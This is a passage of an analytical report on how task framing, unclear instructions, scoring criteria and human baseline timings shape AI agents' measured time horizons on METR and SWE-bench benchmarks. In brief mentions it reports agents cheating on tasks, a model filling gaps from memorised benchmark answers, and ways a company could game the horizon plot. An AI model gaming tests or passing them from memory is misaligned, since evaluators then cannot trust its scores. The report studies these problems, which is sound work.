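Nadgir and colleagues also ran a small randomized study in which five of the researchers reproduced results from 20 papers over 50 sessions, half with an agent's help and half without. Sessions without help lasted 2.11 times as long, and five of those 25 hit the three-hour limit. When asked where the agent had been useful, participants named environment setup in all 25 assisted sessions, more often than any other step. These answers are impressions, not measured times, and the researchers had already prepared containers with general support for Python and R. Still, the answers suggest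 that setup takes a meaningful part of the human time.

### The agent's own equipment

Opus 4.5 scored 78% before the grading repairs with Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding tool, as its scaffold. The same model scored 42% in CORE-Agent, the scaffold Kapoor's team had been using. The older Opus 4.1, however, did almost ten points better in CORE-Agent than in Claude Code. Kapoor's team was unsure why the models differed, but suggested that detailed instructions written for weaker models might hold back stronger ones, or that Anthropic had tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code.

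A gap of this size would be a serious problem for time horizons if METR's scaffolds held models back in the same way. In METR's *Measuring Time Horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), Nikola Jurkovic tested whether they do, using METR's tasks. METR normally uses ReAct, a simple loop in which the agent acts, looks at the result and acts again, or Triframe, which generates several possible actions at each step and picks the best-rated one. Jurkovic compared Opus 4.5 in ReAct and Claude Code, and GPT-5 in Triframe and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

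Neither difference was statistically significant. When Jurkovic re-estimated the horizons many times on resampled data, Opus 4.5's horizon was longer in Claude Code 50.7% of the time, and GPT-5's was longer in Codex only 14.5% of the time. Quadrupling Claude Code's text budget barely changed its result.

The two findings are compatible. METR picks a scaffold that suits each model, and both of its scaffolds are general, whereas CORE-Agent contained detailed advice developed from GPT-4o's mistakes. An unsuitable scaffold can evidently lower a model's score a lot, while switching between suitable scaffolds makes little difference that METR can detect. METR's confidence intervals are wide, however, so it could have missed a moderate effect. Jurkovic thought it plausible that a version of GPT-5 trained for Codex would do better in Codex, though probably not by more than a factor of two. A factor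 of two would still equal more than four months of progress at METR's 131-day doubling time.

At the end of many of these runs, GPT-5 in Codex offered to do further work if the user wanted it, although there was no user. People mostly use such tools interactively and can correct a misunderstanding as they go. Nobody can do that in an automated test, so the task description has to be complete from the start.

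### Removing unclear issues

The issues in SWE-bench were messages between people who could ask one another questions. In 2024, OpenAI had 93 software developers review 1,699 of these issues to find out which made fair tasks. Three developers rated each issue from 0 to 3, both for missing information in the description and for tests that might reject a valid solution. OpenAI excluded an issue if any of the three gave it a 2 or 3 for either problem. Reviewers flagged 38.3% for unclear descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests, and the process excluded 68.3% in all. OpenAI drew the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified from the rest.

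One excluded issue came from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user had noticed that a function ignored one of its settings and wondered whether this was a mistake. The hidden tests required a warning that the setting was being deprecated, in the exact words the maintainers had agreed on in a discussion the agent could not see. A skilled engineer with unlimited time would almost certainly fail this task.

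GPT-4o's best score was 33.2% on the filtered set and 16% on the original. The filtered set contains a larger share of quick tasks, but success also rose within individual difficulty levels, most clearly in the two easiest. OpenAI took this as evidence that the filter had removed impossible tasks rather than merely difficult ones.

The filter missed many faults, and OpenAI stopped using the benchmark in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers reviewed 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in the tests or description of at least 59.4% of them. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark, well above Epoch AI's estimate of 5 to 10%. In one task, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that did not appear in the issue. In another,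 the tests covered three bugs, but the description mentioned only one.

OpenAI's other reason was that models had seen the answers. Every leading model it tested could reproduce the developers' fix or exact details of the description for at least some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of these, the tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the description did not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2 filled this gap from memory, as its reasoning mentioned that Django, the project involved, had introduced such a setting around that version.

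### Writing down the missing requirements

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) completed the instructions instead of discarding unclear issues. It collected 1,865 problems from 41 repositories, including private code bought from startups. The developers' solutions average 107 lines across four files. Engineers built a working container for each task, and human writers added a list of requirements. Where a task creates or changes public functions or classes, the writers also added an "interface" that gives their names, inputs and file paths.

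The researchers also ran two models with only the problem statement.

| Model | Statement, requirements and interface | Statement only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 25.9% | 8.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 8.2% |

About two thirds of the successes disappeared. Deng and colleagues attribute this mainly to the tests, which accept only a narrow range of solutions and may reject a good one because a function has a different name. The comparison does not separate such rejections from cases where the agent misunderstood the request or never found the right code.

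All three are likely, because the additions contain more than arbitrary names. One example task in the paper is to add Google Books as an information source for an online library. The problem statement explains the aim, and the requirements name four files to change, specify a new function and describe when the program should fall back on the new source. A developer with only the problem statement would have to find those files and make some of those decisions. Deng and colleagues write that their main results measure whether a model can carry out a repair "after being given significant details", rather than whether it can resolve ambiguity.

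OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified but retracted the advice within months. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30% of the public tasks are broken. An automated review with a human making the final decision found faults in 27.4% of them, and a panel of engineers found faults in 34.1%. Some prompts still omitted requirements that the tests enforced. In one case from The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the description specified one space but the hidden test required two. A separate audit, in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, estimated that 15 to 24% of tasks are unsolvable and argued that they tested whether a model could guess what the maintainers wanted or had memorized the tasks.

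Top models nonetheless passed 80.3% of the public tasks. If 27 to 34% of the tasks are broken, such a model must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least 8 to 14% of the benchmark. Tests that accept incomplete fixes account for only 4 to 9%. On the rest, the model presumably met unstated requirements through a lucky guess or from memory.

### Vague requests, with and without someone to ask

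In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o shorten the 500 clear issues in SWE-bench Verified to make them vague. The short versions kept the technical terms but left out much of the detail, especially code and error messages. Agents worked from the full issue, the short version alone, or the short version with a simulated user they could question. The simulated user, also GPT-4o, was given the full issue and was told which files needed changing.

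All six models did worst with the short version alone and best with the full issue. Asking questions about the short version raised success by up to 74% in relative terms. With questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with full instructions, DeepSeek-v2 59% and Llama 3.1 70B 54%. This experiment required agents to ask questions, which they almost never did otherwise. In another experiment, agents received either version and could choose whether to ask. Sonnet 4 distinguished the two versions 89% of the time when the prompt stressed that questions were critical, but Qwen 3 Coder never asked a question, however the prompt was worded.

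Some agents also asked where the relevant files were. Claude Sonnet 3.5 resolved 60% of issues when it got this information and 38% when it did not. For the newer Sonnet 4, the figures were 67% and 61%, and Qwen 3 Coder did slightly worse with the information. The agents chose when to ask, so the two groups of issues may differ in difficulty, but the pattern fits the expectation that newer agents need less help finding code.

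Naturally unclear issues contain more error messages, code and steps for reproducing a problem than the short versions do, so the experiment probably overstates how much missing information reduces an agent's success in practice. The simulated user may be more cooperative than a busy colleague. *SWE-INTERACT* (2026) applies a similar method to longer work, turning 75 fully specified tasks into sessions in which a simulated user introduces the task and guides the agent. *Asking What Matters* (2026) measures which kinds of missing information affect success most.

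The vague version without questions is a basic problem for measuring a time horizon because there is no reliable human time to compare the agent with. Vijayvargiya and colleagues define an underspecified issue as one that lacks information an expert would need to produce a successful solution, so a person working alone cannot be expected to finish. An evaluator could time people who are allowed to ask questions, but would then have to decide whether to count the time spent waiting for replies.

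### Guesswork or part of the job

Those who favor complete instructions argue that an unclear task with a hidden test measures guessing. The horizon calculation supports their argument, because unclear instructions can lower an agent's horizon even when they affect people and agents equally. Suppose a one-hour task has two reasonable readings and the tests accept only one. Half of the people choose the wrong reading and fail, but METR leaves failed attempts out of the human time, so the task still counts as one hour. An agent that would succeed 70.7% of the time on a clear version also chooses the right reading half the time, so its success rate falls to 35.4%. Under the constant-hazard model, its horizon on this task drops from 120 minutes to 40 without any change in its ability to do the work.

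The objection is that working out what people want is a large part of professional work. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that real tasks can be underspecified, and that solving them typically takes extended communication among users, contributors and maintainers. Their lists of requirements record the outcome of such communication, so an agent given one starts after somebody else has worked out what is wanted. This can matter a great deal, as shown by the contractor's unfinished work on METR's one-sentence issue about reweighting runs.

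Both arguments are right, but about different kinds of gaps in the instructions. In its audit of SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI distinguished ambiguity that an engineer can resolve by studying nearby code and the project's conventions from information that is missing. Evaluators have good reason to leave resolvable ambiguity in a task, because people need time to work through it and that time counts toward the horizon. Missing information is different because an employee would normally ask for it, and an agent tested alone has nobody to ask.

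SWE-bench Pro's lists include exact names and messages that nobody could deduce, but also file locations that an engineer could find by reading the code. For the scikit-learn issue, it would have been enough to add that the function should warn users and to give the wording of the warning. The agent and the timed person would still have had to find the function and work out how to change it.

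## What the benchmark data show about framing

The tasks in METR's suite are framed in many different ways. They vary in whether the agent can test its work as often as it likes or gets no feedback until the end, and in whether the instructions fully explain how the computer will score the answer or leave part of that to judgment. Researchers can therefore look for framing effects in existing results by checking which kinds of task agents do worse on than the human times predict. This costs far less than running new experiments, but tasks that differ in framing usually differ in other ways too.

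### Messier tasks

Kwa and colleagues made the first attempt in 2025, listing 16 features that they expected to be common in real work and to make tasks harder for agents. These include having no way to check an answer before submitting it, scoring rules that the instructions do not fully explain, irreversible mistakes, and an environment that changes while the agent works. Two contractors and a researcher marked which features were present in each HCAST and RE-Bench task, and the number of features is the task's messiness score. Most of the features depend on the instructions, the environment or the scoring, so the score is a rough measure of framing, but it does not cover hints or fault locations.

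The tasks were fairly clean. They averaged 3.2 of the 16 features, and none had more than eight. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would have between nine and 15.

They then compared each task's success rate with the rate its length predicted. Success rates were about 8 percentage points lower for each additional feature, and messiness explained about a quarter of the variation that length did not (an R² of 0.25). On METR's curve with a slope of 1, a fall from 50% to 42% corresponds to a 28% shorter horizon.

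The people METR timed faced the same missing tests and vague scoring rules as the agents, so any delay these caused is already included in a task's length. If the 8 points reflect a real effect, messiness hurts agents more than it slows people down. Records of individual runs contain possible explanations. In one task, agents were told that a local document described an API (a set of commands for communicating with a program), but they typically guessed the commands first and read the document only after an error. Two of the tasks that were hardest for their length asked agents to work out a hidden function and gave them a reason to limit how often they tested it.

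On tasks of under an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and the cleaner half. Kwa and colleagues found no sign of a plateau on the messier tasks. But equal gains in percentage points do not imply equal growth in horizons. On METR's curve with a slope of 1, going from 10% to 50% success multiplies the horizon by nine, while going from 40% to 80% multiplies it by six. The result is therefore stronger evidence against a stall on messy tasks than for a common doubling time.

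Kwa and colleagues also warn that they chose the features partly because they thought models at the time struggled with them. This choice probably exaggerates the link between messiness and failure, and so the scores may predict less well for models released much later. A weakness can disappear quickly. In data that METR published in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 never solved one version of symbolic regression, one of the two hidden-function tasks, but its successor, Opus 4.6, solved that version in 83% of runs.

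### Tasks that are easy for their length

Tasks that are unexpectedly easy or hard for one model tend to be so for others. Kwa and colleagues removed the effect of task length and found that the remaining variation in success had an average correlation of 0.38 between models. Something other than length must make certain tasks easier for many models.

*Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* (2026), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, explores the "spike" in agents' abilities, meaning that they are much stronger at some kinds of work than at others. One popular explanation is that they do best on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. If this is right, framing should matter a great deal, because the evaluator decides whether an agent can check its work.

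The study used GPT-5.4 to grade each HCAST and RE-Bench task on about 25 yes-or-no properties, placing the model inside the task with the same tools an agent would have. Several properties concerned framing, including whether the agent could check its exact score any number of times, received useful error messages, could recover from mistakes and had internet access. The study then compared these properties with how far four recent models had exceeded or fallen short of the success rates their time horizons predicted.

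Almost none of the task properties had a clear effect. The three that the study had named in advance as most promising had small effects, one of them in the opposite direction from what was expected. In the wider set, only one property had a statistically significant effect in the expected direction, and it barely reached significance on one of three measures. That property was whether an agent could solve the task by combining approaches it already knew, which has more to do with the models' training than with the framing.

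This test could easily have missed a real effect. METR's tasks are all software tasks that a computer can score, so they exclude the vague, hard-to-check work where the contrast should be greatest. The grader did not see model solutions, which might have helped it judge how much new thinking a task required. A yes-or-no answer also hides differences of degree, and agents that cheated scored zero even on tasks they might have solved without cheating. Errors in the human times add noise, because a task with an inflated time looks easy for its length.

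Kwa and colleagues used human judgments and models released up to early 2025, while the LessWrong study used an AI grader and models from late 2025 and 2026. The LessWrong result may differ from the earlier messiness result because newer models handle missing feedback better, or because the original features fitted the older models' weaknesses too closely. Either way, the figure of 8 points per feature is not safe to apply to current agents.

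### Where human time stops predicting difficulty

Both analyses use METR's curve to calculate the expected success rate for a task of a given length. If the curve has the wrong shape, an ordinary task can look unexpectedly easy or hard. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested the curve's shape in October 2026 using METR's public results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs.

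Instead of assuming, as METR's curve does, that each doubling of human time adds equal difficulty, Nguyen and Fithian let the data decide. They used item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of students from the same set of answers. In their main model, an AI's chance p of completing a task is given by

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − βθ

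Here α is the AI's ability, θ is the task's difficulty, and β sets how strongly difficulty affects success. The difficulty has its own equation:

θ = f(log t) + family effect + task effect

The function f converts human time t into expected difficulty. The family effect allows similar tasks to be harder or easier as a group, and the task effect covers what is specific to one task. In METR's model, f is a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian used a spline, a smooth curve built from several pieces, that could flatten but never fall. All 26 AIs share the same f, so the results from each help determine its shape. The model also accounts for the tendency of repeated runs of one AI on one task to have the same outcome.

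Human time predicts difficulty well over the whole range, and f is close to a straight line for most of it. Between about two and 30 minutes, however, f is nearly flat, so a task that takes people 25 minutes is, on average, barely harder for an AI than one that takes them three. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

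To check that the bend was not an artifact of fitting, they repeatedly left out about a fifth of the 79 task families and predicted the results on them. The new model was more accurate than a version of METR's model on all 12 measures. The improvement was concentrated among AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mainly from the GPT-4 period, and for most individual AIs it was too small to distinguish from chance. For the strongest AIs, the old and new curves are nearly the same.

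In the flat stretch, difficulty barely rises with task length, so a small change in an AI's success rate corresponds to a large change in its horizon. A slightly more helpful prompt could have moved a GPT-4-era model's horizon by many minutes, but the same improvement would have a much smaller proportional effect on a horizon of several hours.

Who is timed also has a large effect in this range. METR's baseliners averaged 33 minutes on a few SWE-bench Verified tasks that are counted as taking an engineer who knows the code about four minutes. Those two figures lie near opposite ends of the flat stretch. For tasks of this size, human time may reflect what the person already knew as much as how hard the task is.

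Reading time could be another cause, since baseliners spent 25 to 75% of their time on short tasks reading instructions or working out how to submit. Nobody has tested this hypothesis, and it works only if reading time varies between tasks. A fixed overhead on every task would make the curve steeper, because the work would grow by a larger factor than the total time. But if two tasks each contain 4 minutes of work, and one has 1 minute of instructions while the other has 12, they take people 5 and 16 minutes. An agent that reads both sets of instructions in seconds may find the two tasks equally hard. Enough pairs like this would flatten the curve.

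METR's recordings could settle this if someone used them to separate reading time from working time. If working time alone predicted how hard tasks between two and 30 minutes are for AI, the way METR times people would explain much of the flat stretch. Otherwise, something else would have to be the cause, perhaps the tasks METR happened to include at those lengths.

Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the ability scores α without converting them into human time. After rescaling to the same units, these scores almost exactly reproduced METR's published horizons (R² = 0.996), more closely than the improved horizons did. So the spacing between models on METR's chart comes almost entirely from their records of success and failure, and the human times mainly supply the units. If evaluators changed the framing only for the people being timed, the ability scores could stay much the same while the corresponding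 hours changed.

Nguyen and Fithian assume that the tasks represent real work and that human time has the same meaning from one task to the next. Differences in context put both assumptions in doubt. They also see no reason why the straight line should continue for tasks longer than those in the suite, which ends at about 30 hours.

### How much the human times matter

Alexander Barry analyzed the suite for METR in March 2026 and measured how unreliable the human times are. Where several people had completed the same task, about 80% of individual times fell within a factor of three of the estimated true length. Where METR had both an expert's estimate and real timings, 80% of the estimates fell within a factor of four. Most of the longest tasks have only an expert's estimate.

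Random errors of this kind make the largest values in a list of times more likely to be too high than too low. Some tasks that METR counts as 10 or 20 hours long are therefore probably shorter, and agents that complete them get too much credit. Barry compared this problem with other choices in the analysis.

| Change to METR's analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Use another reasonable success curve | Up to 35% shorter for recent models |
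| Count no task as longer than eight hours | 10 to 15% shorter for recent models |
| Correct for random errors in human times | About 30% shorter for leading models, but anything from 0 to 60% is possible |
| Leave out tasks with public solutions | Usually within 5 to 10%, but 40% shorter for Claude Opus 4.6 |

In the last row, removing the public tasks reduced Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to just over seven. Nearly all of the difference came from RE-Bench, where Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks, and Barry thinks the scores are probably genuine. But the eight-hour rating of RE-Bench tasks is a convention, so several hours of Opus 4.6's horizon depended on how METR framed five open-ended problems.

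Barry considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty and calls human time "a very imperfect proxy" for how difficult a task is for a model. Most of the alternative statistical choices left the horizons inside METR's published confidence intervals, but those intervals often extend by a factor of two in each direction, so a horizon could change substantially and still fall inside them.

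In November 2026, ErnestScribbler examined how the same uncertainties affect the trend in time horizons. METR treats the human completion time for each task as exactly known, even when it is based on one or two people or on a guess. When the reanalysis accounted for this uncertainty, the horizons' confidence intervals widened by only 14%, and the doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation.

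Errors in the human timings are more serious when they all go in the same direction. If METR's timings were all too long or too short by as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. That is 1.2 doublings, or about five months of progress at METR's rate of one doubling every 131 days. Changing how much context the timed people have would cause this kind of error, and the five- to 18-fold gap between METR's contractors and maintainers was several times larger. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* reports that horizons measured relative to human success rates are similarly sensitive to the human timings.

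ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger baseliners. That would make the times for those tasks too short compared with the rest, which might bias the doubling time itself. If the effect grew steadily to a factor of two on the longest tasks, the true doubling time would be 7% shorter than the measured one over METR's full range of task lengths, or 17% shorter over the range from half an hour to 16 hours. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check who did which tasks.

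### The critics' case

Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* (2026) that nobody can draw meaningful conclusions from the benchmark, partly because of its tasks. No model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of METR's original suite. Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result, because messier tasks are closer to real software work.

The 30% figure is a raw success rate, and length explains some of it because the messier tasks are also longer. Messiness still lowered success after Kwa and colleagues allowed for length. The complaint that readers mistake a horizon on clean tasks for a horizon on real work is fair. Thomas Kwa, a main author of the original paper, accepts much of it in the January 2026 note for METR and lists low context, clear definitions and lack of messiness among the ways the benchmark differs from the real world. Better task design may not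 remove another obstacle, which is that companies can train models on any task that a computer can score. To avoid overestimating real-world performance, METR would have to build more realistic tasks than the companies use in training, which is hard.

Witkin's other main criticism concerns the human times. METR recruited baseliners mainly through its employees' professional networks, and only about three people completed each HCAST task. METR paid them by the hour, so they earned more by working slowly, and only the fastest person on a task received the bonus for speed. Many baseliners also lacked expertise in the specific problem. Witkin concludes that the human times are too long and therefore inflate the models' time horizons.

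The pay scheme may also have had the opposite effect, since Kwa and colleagues report that it encouraged people to guess quickly or give up early and move on to tasks they expected to pay more. Nobody has measured which incentive was stronger. In the January note, Kwa agrees that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than METR's baseliners. Kwa also says that different conventions for human times could change horizons by more than a factor of 1.25, but considers consistency more important than any particular convention.

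Witkin replies that the errors are not consistent. Very short tasks leave little room for improvement, but a specialist might do long ones in much less time. Better baselines would then compress the range of human times and make progress look slower. This is possible, but the few timings on SWE-bench Verified suggest the opposite, since familiarity with the code seemed to help proportionally more on short tasks. However, knowing a codebase is not the same as knowing a field. Witkin's concern, the SWE-bench timings and the bias that ErnestScribbler could not test all suggest that the trend may be wrong, but not all in the same direction.

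Witkin also pointed out that METR's confidence intervals ignore uncertainty in the human times, and expected intervals that included it to be enormous. ErnestScribbler later calculated that including it widens the intervals much less than Witkin expected. But the calculation could not correct for an unrepresentative group of baseliners, which was the larger part of Witkin's complaint.

Models may also have seen some of the tasks before. Witkin estimates that there was some risk of this for almost two thirds of the HCAST tasks in the original suite. Barry compared public and private tasks and found little difference for most models, but the public group included only tasks whose descriptions and solutions METR lists as public, a narrower group than Witkin's.

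Some readers defended the trend by pointing to METR's follow-up work in other fields, where horizons also grew quickly. In a reply on Transformer, the site that published the piece, Witkin objected that those benchmarks share the same faults and that annotators guessed many of the times humans would need for the tasks. Kwa's note supports a more limited claim than the defenders made, because horizons in mathematics are fairly similar to those in software, but those for using a computer through its screen are 40 to 100 times shorter. A statement about an agent's horizon therefore needs to name the kind of work.

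*How to game the METR plot* (2025), by the LessWrong user shash42, points out that METR's original suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range where the horizons of 2025's leading models fell. The topics of these tasks were public, so a company could raise its model's horizon by training on similar problems, perhaps without meaning to. The post also suggests that the horizon may provide little information beyond an ordinary benchmark score.

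In the discussion of the post, one reader replied that the exponential trend appears with many different success curves, not just the one METR chose. This supports the trend but doesn't address how well the tasks cover any one range, and Kwa largely agrees with the critics about coverage. METR put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa reports having no idea whether the true value is 3.5 hours or 6.5, and sees little point in caring whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the last one. METR has since enlarged the suite, but the effect of the RE-Bench tasks on Opus 4.6 shows that a handful of tasks could still move a leading model's horizon by hours.

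Nguyen and Fithian's ability scores partly support shash42's second point, because they reproduce METR's chart without converting difficulty back into human time. But ability scores have no natural unit. Human time lets readers relate a model's score to a job that takes an afternoon, though that comparison is only as reliable as the conditions under which the human times were measured.

Gregory Lewis questions the vertical axis in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, an August 2026 essay that Nguyen and Fithian cite. A chart of ability can show which model is better without showing by how much. Degrees of temperature form an interval scale, on which the step from 10 to 20 equals the step from 20 to 30. METR's chart gives equal space to equal multiples of human time, but these may not represent equal increases in ability. They apparently do not in the flat stretch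 between two and 30 minutes.

Kwa describes the horizon as a way to turn benchmark results and human timings into an intuitive measure, and does not claim that each doubling is an equal step in ability. Kwa also warns that doubling the horizon does not double the amount of work that can be automated. An AI that needs help half as often may fail in more complicated ways, so each failure may take a person longer to repair. Estimating the long-run doubling time or the date of a one-month horizon, which Kwa still puts at about 2030, does not require equal steps in ability, but the date does require "one month" to have a clear meaning.

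As time horizons grow, framing makes it harder to say what they mean. All tasks in METR's original suite were self-contained, while most human projects that last months involve other people. Kwa asks whether a three-year horizon would mean that an AI could replace a person who gets regular feedback from a manager, or that it could do the whole job alone. Kwa says there is no right answer, because none of the tasks involved repeated exchanges with a person.

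### Framing and length change together

None of these analyses used randomly assigned framings. A task with vague scoring rules may also be longer, come from a different field and require rarer knowledge. Statistical adjustment can account only for recorded differences, such as how long the task takes a human. The lower success rate on messy tasks could therefore come from the messiness or from something that tends to accompany it.

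*5 hypotheses for why models fail on long tasks*, written by someone who has worked at METR, suggests that long tasks may be harder partly because they are less well defined. A one-minute coding job might be a simple database query with an obviously correct answer, while longer jobs leave more to judgment or taste. This fits METR's data, in which longer tasks have higher messiness scores and very few short tasks are messy. Framing may therefore explain some of the decline in success that METR's curve shows as tasks get longer. If so, a long task with unusually clear instructions would be easier for agents than the time it takes humans suggests, and an agent's horizon would depend on how clearly METR writes its long tasks.

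According to Kwa, METR mostly builds tasks that models cannot do yet but might manage within one or two years. The tasks of a given length are therefore not a neutral sample of the work people do in that time, and their framings may reflect the weaknesses of the models available when METR wrote them. The suite also leaves out most of the framings that matter in offices. No task has more than eight messiness features or involves talking to a colleague, so the data contain no direct evidence about work that does.

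When Kwa and colleagues made the document search task messier by scrambling its file names, o1 succeeded more often, even though messier tasks generally had lower success rates across the suite. A single task cannot overturn that correlation, but this result shows why the average difference between messy and clean tasks is a poor guide to how rewriting a particular task will affect an agent's success.

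## Evidence from real work

Studies of real work include the colleagues, unwritten standards and vague goals that METR's tasks leave out, but they are less controlled in other ways. Workers choose which tasks to give an AI, researchers rarely time a person on the same tasks, and success may depend on the opinion of a maintainer, a user or another model.

### Developers in projects they know

In early 2025, METR ran a randomized trial with developers who had extensive context on their projects. According to the abstract by Becker and colleagues, quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 developers completed 246 tasks in mature open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

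Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but METR (2025) noted in a progress report that the developers thought AI was making them faster.

The trial's paper lists tacit knowledge, which developers rarely write into a request, as one of several likely causes. Others include the developers' familiarity with the code, the size and complexity of the projects, and the unreliability of the AI's output. The trial cannot separate these causes because it varied only access to AI. A developer with five years on a project knows things the AI doesn't, but also needs less help. METR would have to repeat the trial with newcomers to the same projects to distinguish these two effects.

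A slowdown also does not translate directly into a time horizon, because it depends on how fast the person works without the agent as well as on how often the agent succeeds. Suppose an agent succeeds at a task half the time, whoever uses it, and writing the request and checking the result takes 15 minutes. A newcomer who needs 60 minutes to do the task by hand would spend 45 minutes on average by trying the agent first (15 minutes plus a 50% chance of another 60), a saving of 25%. An insider who needs 20 minutes by hand would spend 25 on average, a slowdown of 25%.

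In August 2025, METR began a second experiment with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The developers submitted more than 800 tasks from 143 repositories. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, though the interval runs from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

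METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. In surveys, 30 to 50% of participants said they were holding back some tasks. One described avoiding issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. If a developer had one such issue and eight two-hour issues on which AI saves 5%, AI would cut the total from 36 hours to about 17, a saving of 52%, but the trial would measure a saving of only 5% if the developer withheld the large issue.

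*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) explores how much such selection might matter. It reweights tasks and developers, using assumptions deliberately chosen to favor high speedups, and arrives at a speedup of about 20%.

The update makes the 19% slowdown a result about early-2025 tools rather than a permanent effect of working where context matters. The returning developers still knew far more about their projects than any model did, yet their estimate moved from a slowdown to a speedup. The new developers provide a weak test of the context explanation. Some of their projects were smaller and less mature, so there should have been less tacit knowledge for a model to miss, but their estimated speedup was smaller than the returning developers'. The intervals overlap too much to draw a conclusion from this difference.

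Unattended agents create another problem for this design. Developers often did something else while an agent ran, or ran several agents at once, which made it hard for them to say how long any one task had taken.

### Passing the tests and getting merged

A task's framing includes its criterion for success. "Make the crash stop" and "write a repair that the maintainers will accept" are different tasks, even if both start from the same crash report, and the second may take a person longer.

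In August 2025, METR compared automatic and holistic scoring on 18 tasks, using one model. Automatic scoring meant running the project's tests. For holistic scoring, METR's staff reviewed the whole change as a colleague would. The agent's code often passed all the tests but very rarely passed the review. The tasks were large, with the human developers' changes averaging more than 500 lines.

METR (2026) then made the comparison on SWE-bench Verified, using a sample in which the average human patch changes about 17 lines. Four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 issues, without being told who wrote them. They also reviewed 47 of the original human patches and accepted only 68% of them, although the projects had merged them all. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model whose patches were accepted 34% of the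 time scores 50%.

On this scale, the acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the test pass rate. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed. Some of the rejections were over style, but other patches failed to fix the issue or broke other code. METR also tried a more lenient rule that counted any patch at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human patches met it, but the models' scores were still roughly half their test scores.

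METR calculated time horizons under both criteria from the annotators' estimates of human time.

| Model | Horizon if tests decide | Horizon if maintainers decide |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Old) | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

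Both columns cover the same agents, patches and instructions, so the comparison isolates the effect of the success criterion better than any other study of real work. But the gap is probably smaller than it looks, for two reasons.

METR seems to have fitted the maintainers' curve to their raw decisions, without adjusting for the 68% human rate. An agent as good as the original developers would then score 68% even on tasks well within its ability. Half of the human rate is 34%, and METR's curve with a slope of 1 reaches 34% at 1.9 times the task length at which it reaches 50%. For Sonnet 4.5, using 34% instead of 50% as the threshold lengthens the time horizon based on maintainers' decisions from 8 minutes to about 16.

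The human times also stayed the same when the criterion changed. If the annotators had in mind a fix that only had to work, and a mergeable fix takes twice as long, the maintainers' horizon doubles again, to about 31 minutes. METR asked its maintainers how long they would need to write a proper patch from scratch, but did not use their answers to calculate its horizons.

METR does not regard the gap as a limit on what the models can do. An agent got one attempt, whereas a human contributor normally revises a patch after a maintainer's comments. Better prompting might fix many of the quality problems. For example, maintainers rejected some patches for not meeting the project's own standards, which a newcomer would also have to learn.

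The study provides little evidence about the trend. Acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference was significant only at the 10% level. It shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR kept only the models that were state of the art at release. In scikit-learn, the maintainers' scores rose faster than the test scores.

Automatic tests can also be too strict, as OpenAI found in its audits of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. To check for this, METR had maintainers review failed patches for 27 issues and found a wrongly rejected patch for only one. OpenAI's review of SWE-bench Verified found faults much more often, but it focused on tasks that o3 kept failing, which are more likely to have unfair tests.

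### Users who steer the work

Companies that run AI services can observe far more tasks than any trial can include. Anthropic's Economic Index report of January 2026 used Claude to estimate how long a person would need for the tasks in its usage data and whether Claude had completed them. When companies' software sent Claude requests through the programming interface (API), the success rate fell to 50% for tasks that would take a person about 3.5 hours. In chat, success fell much more slowly as tasks got longer, and the fitted line reached 50% at about 19 hours, which is an extrapolation.

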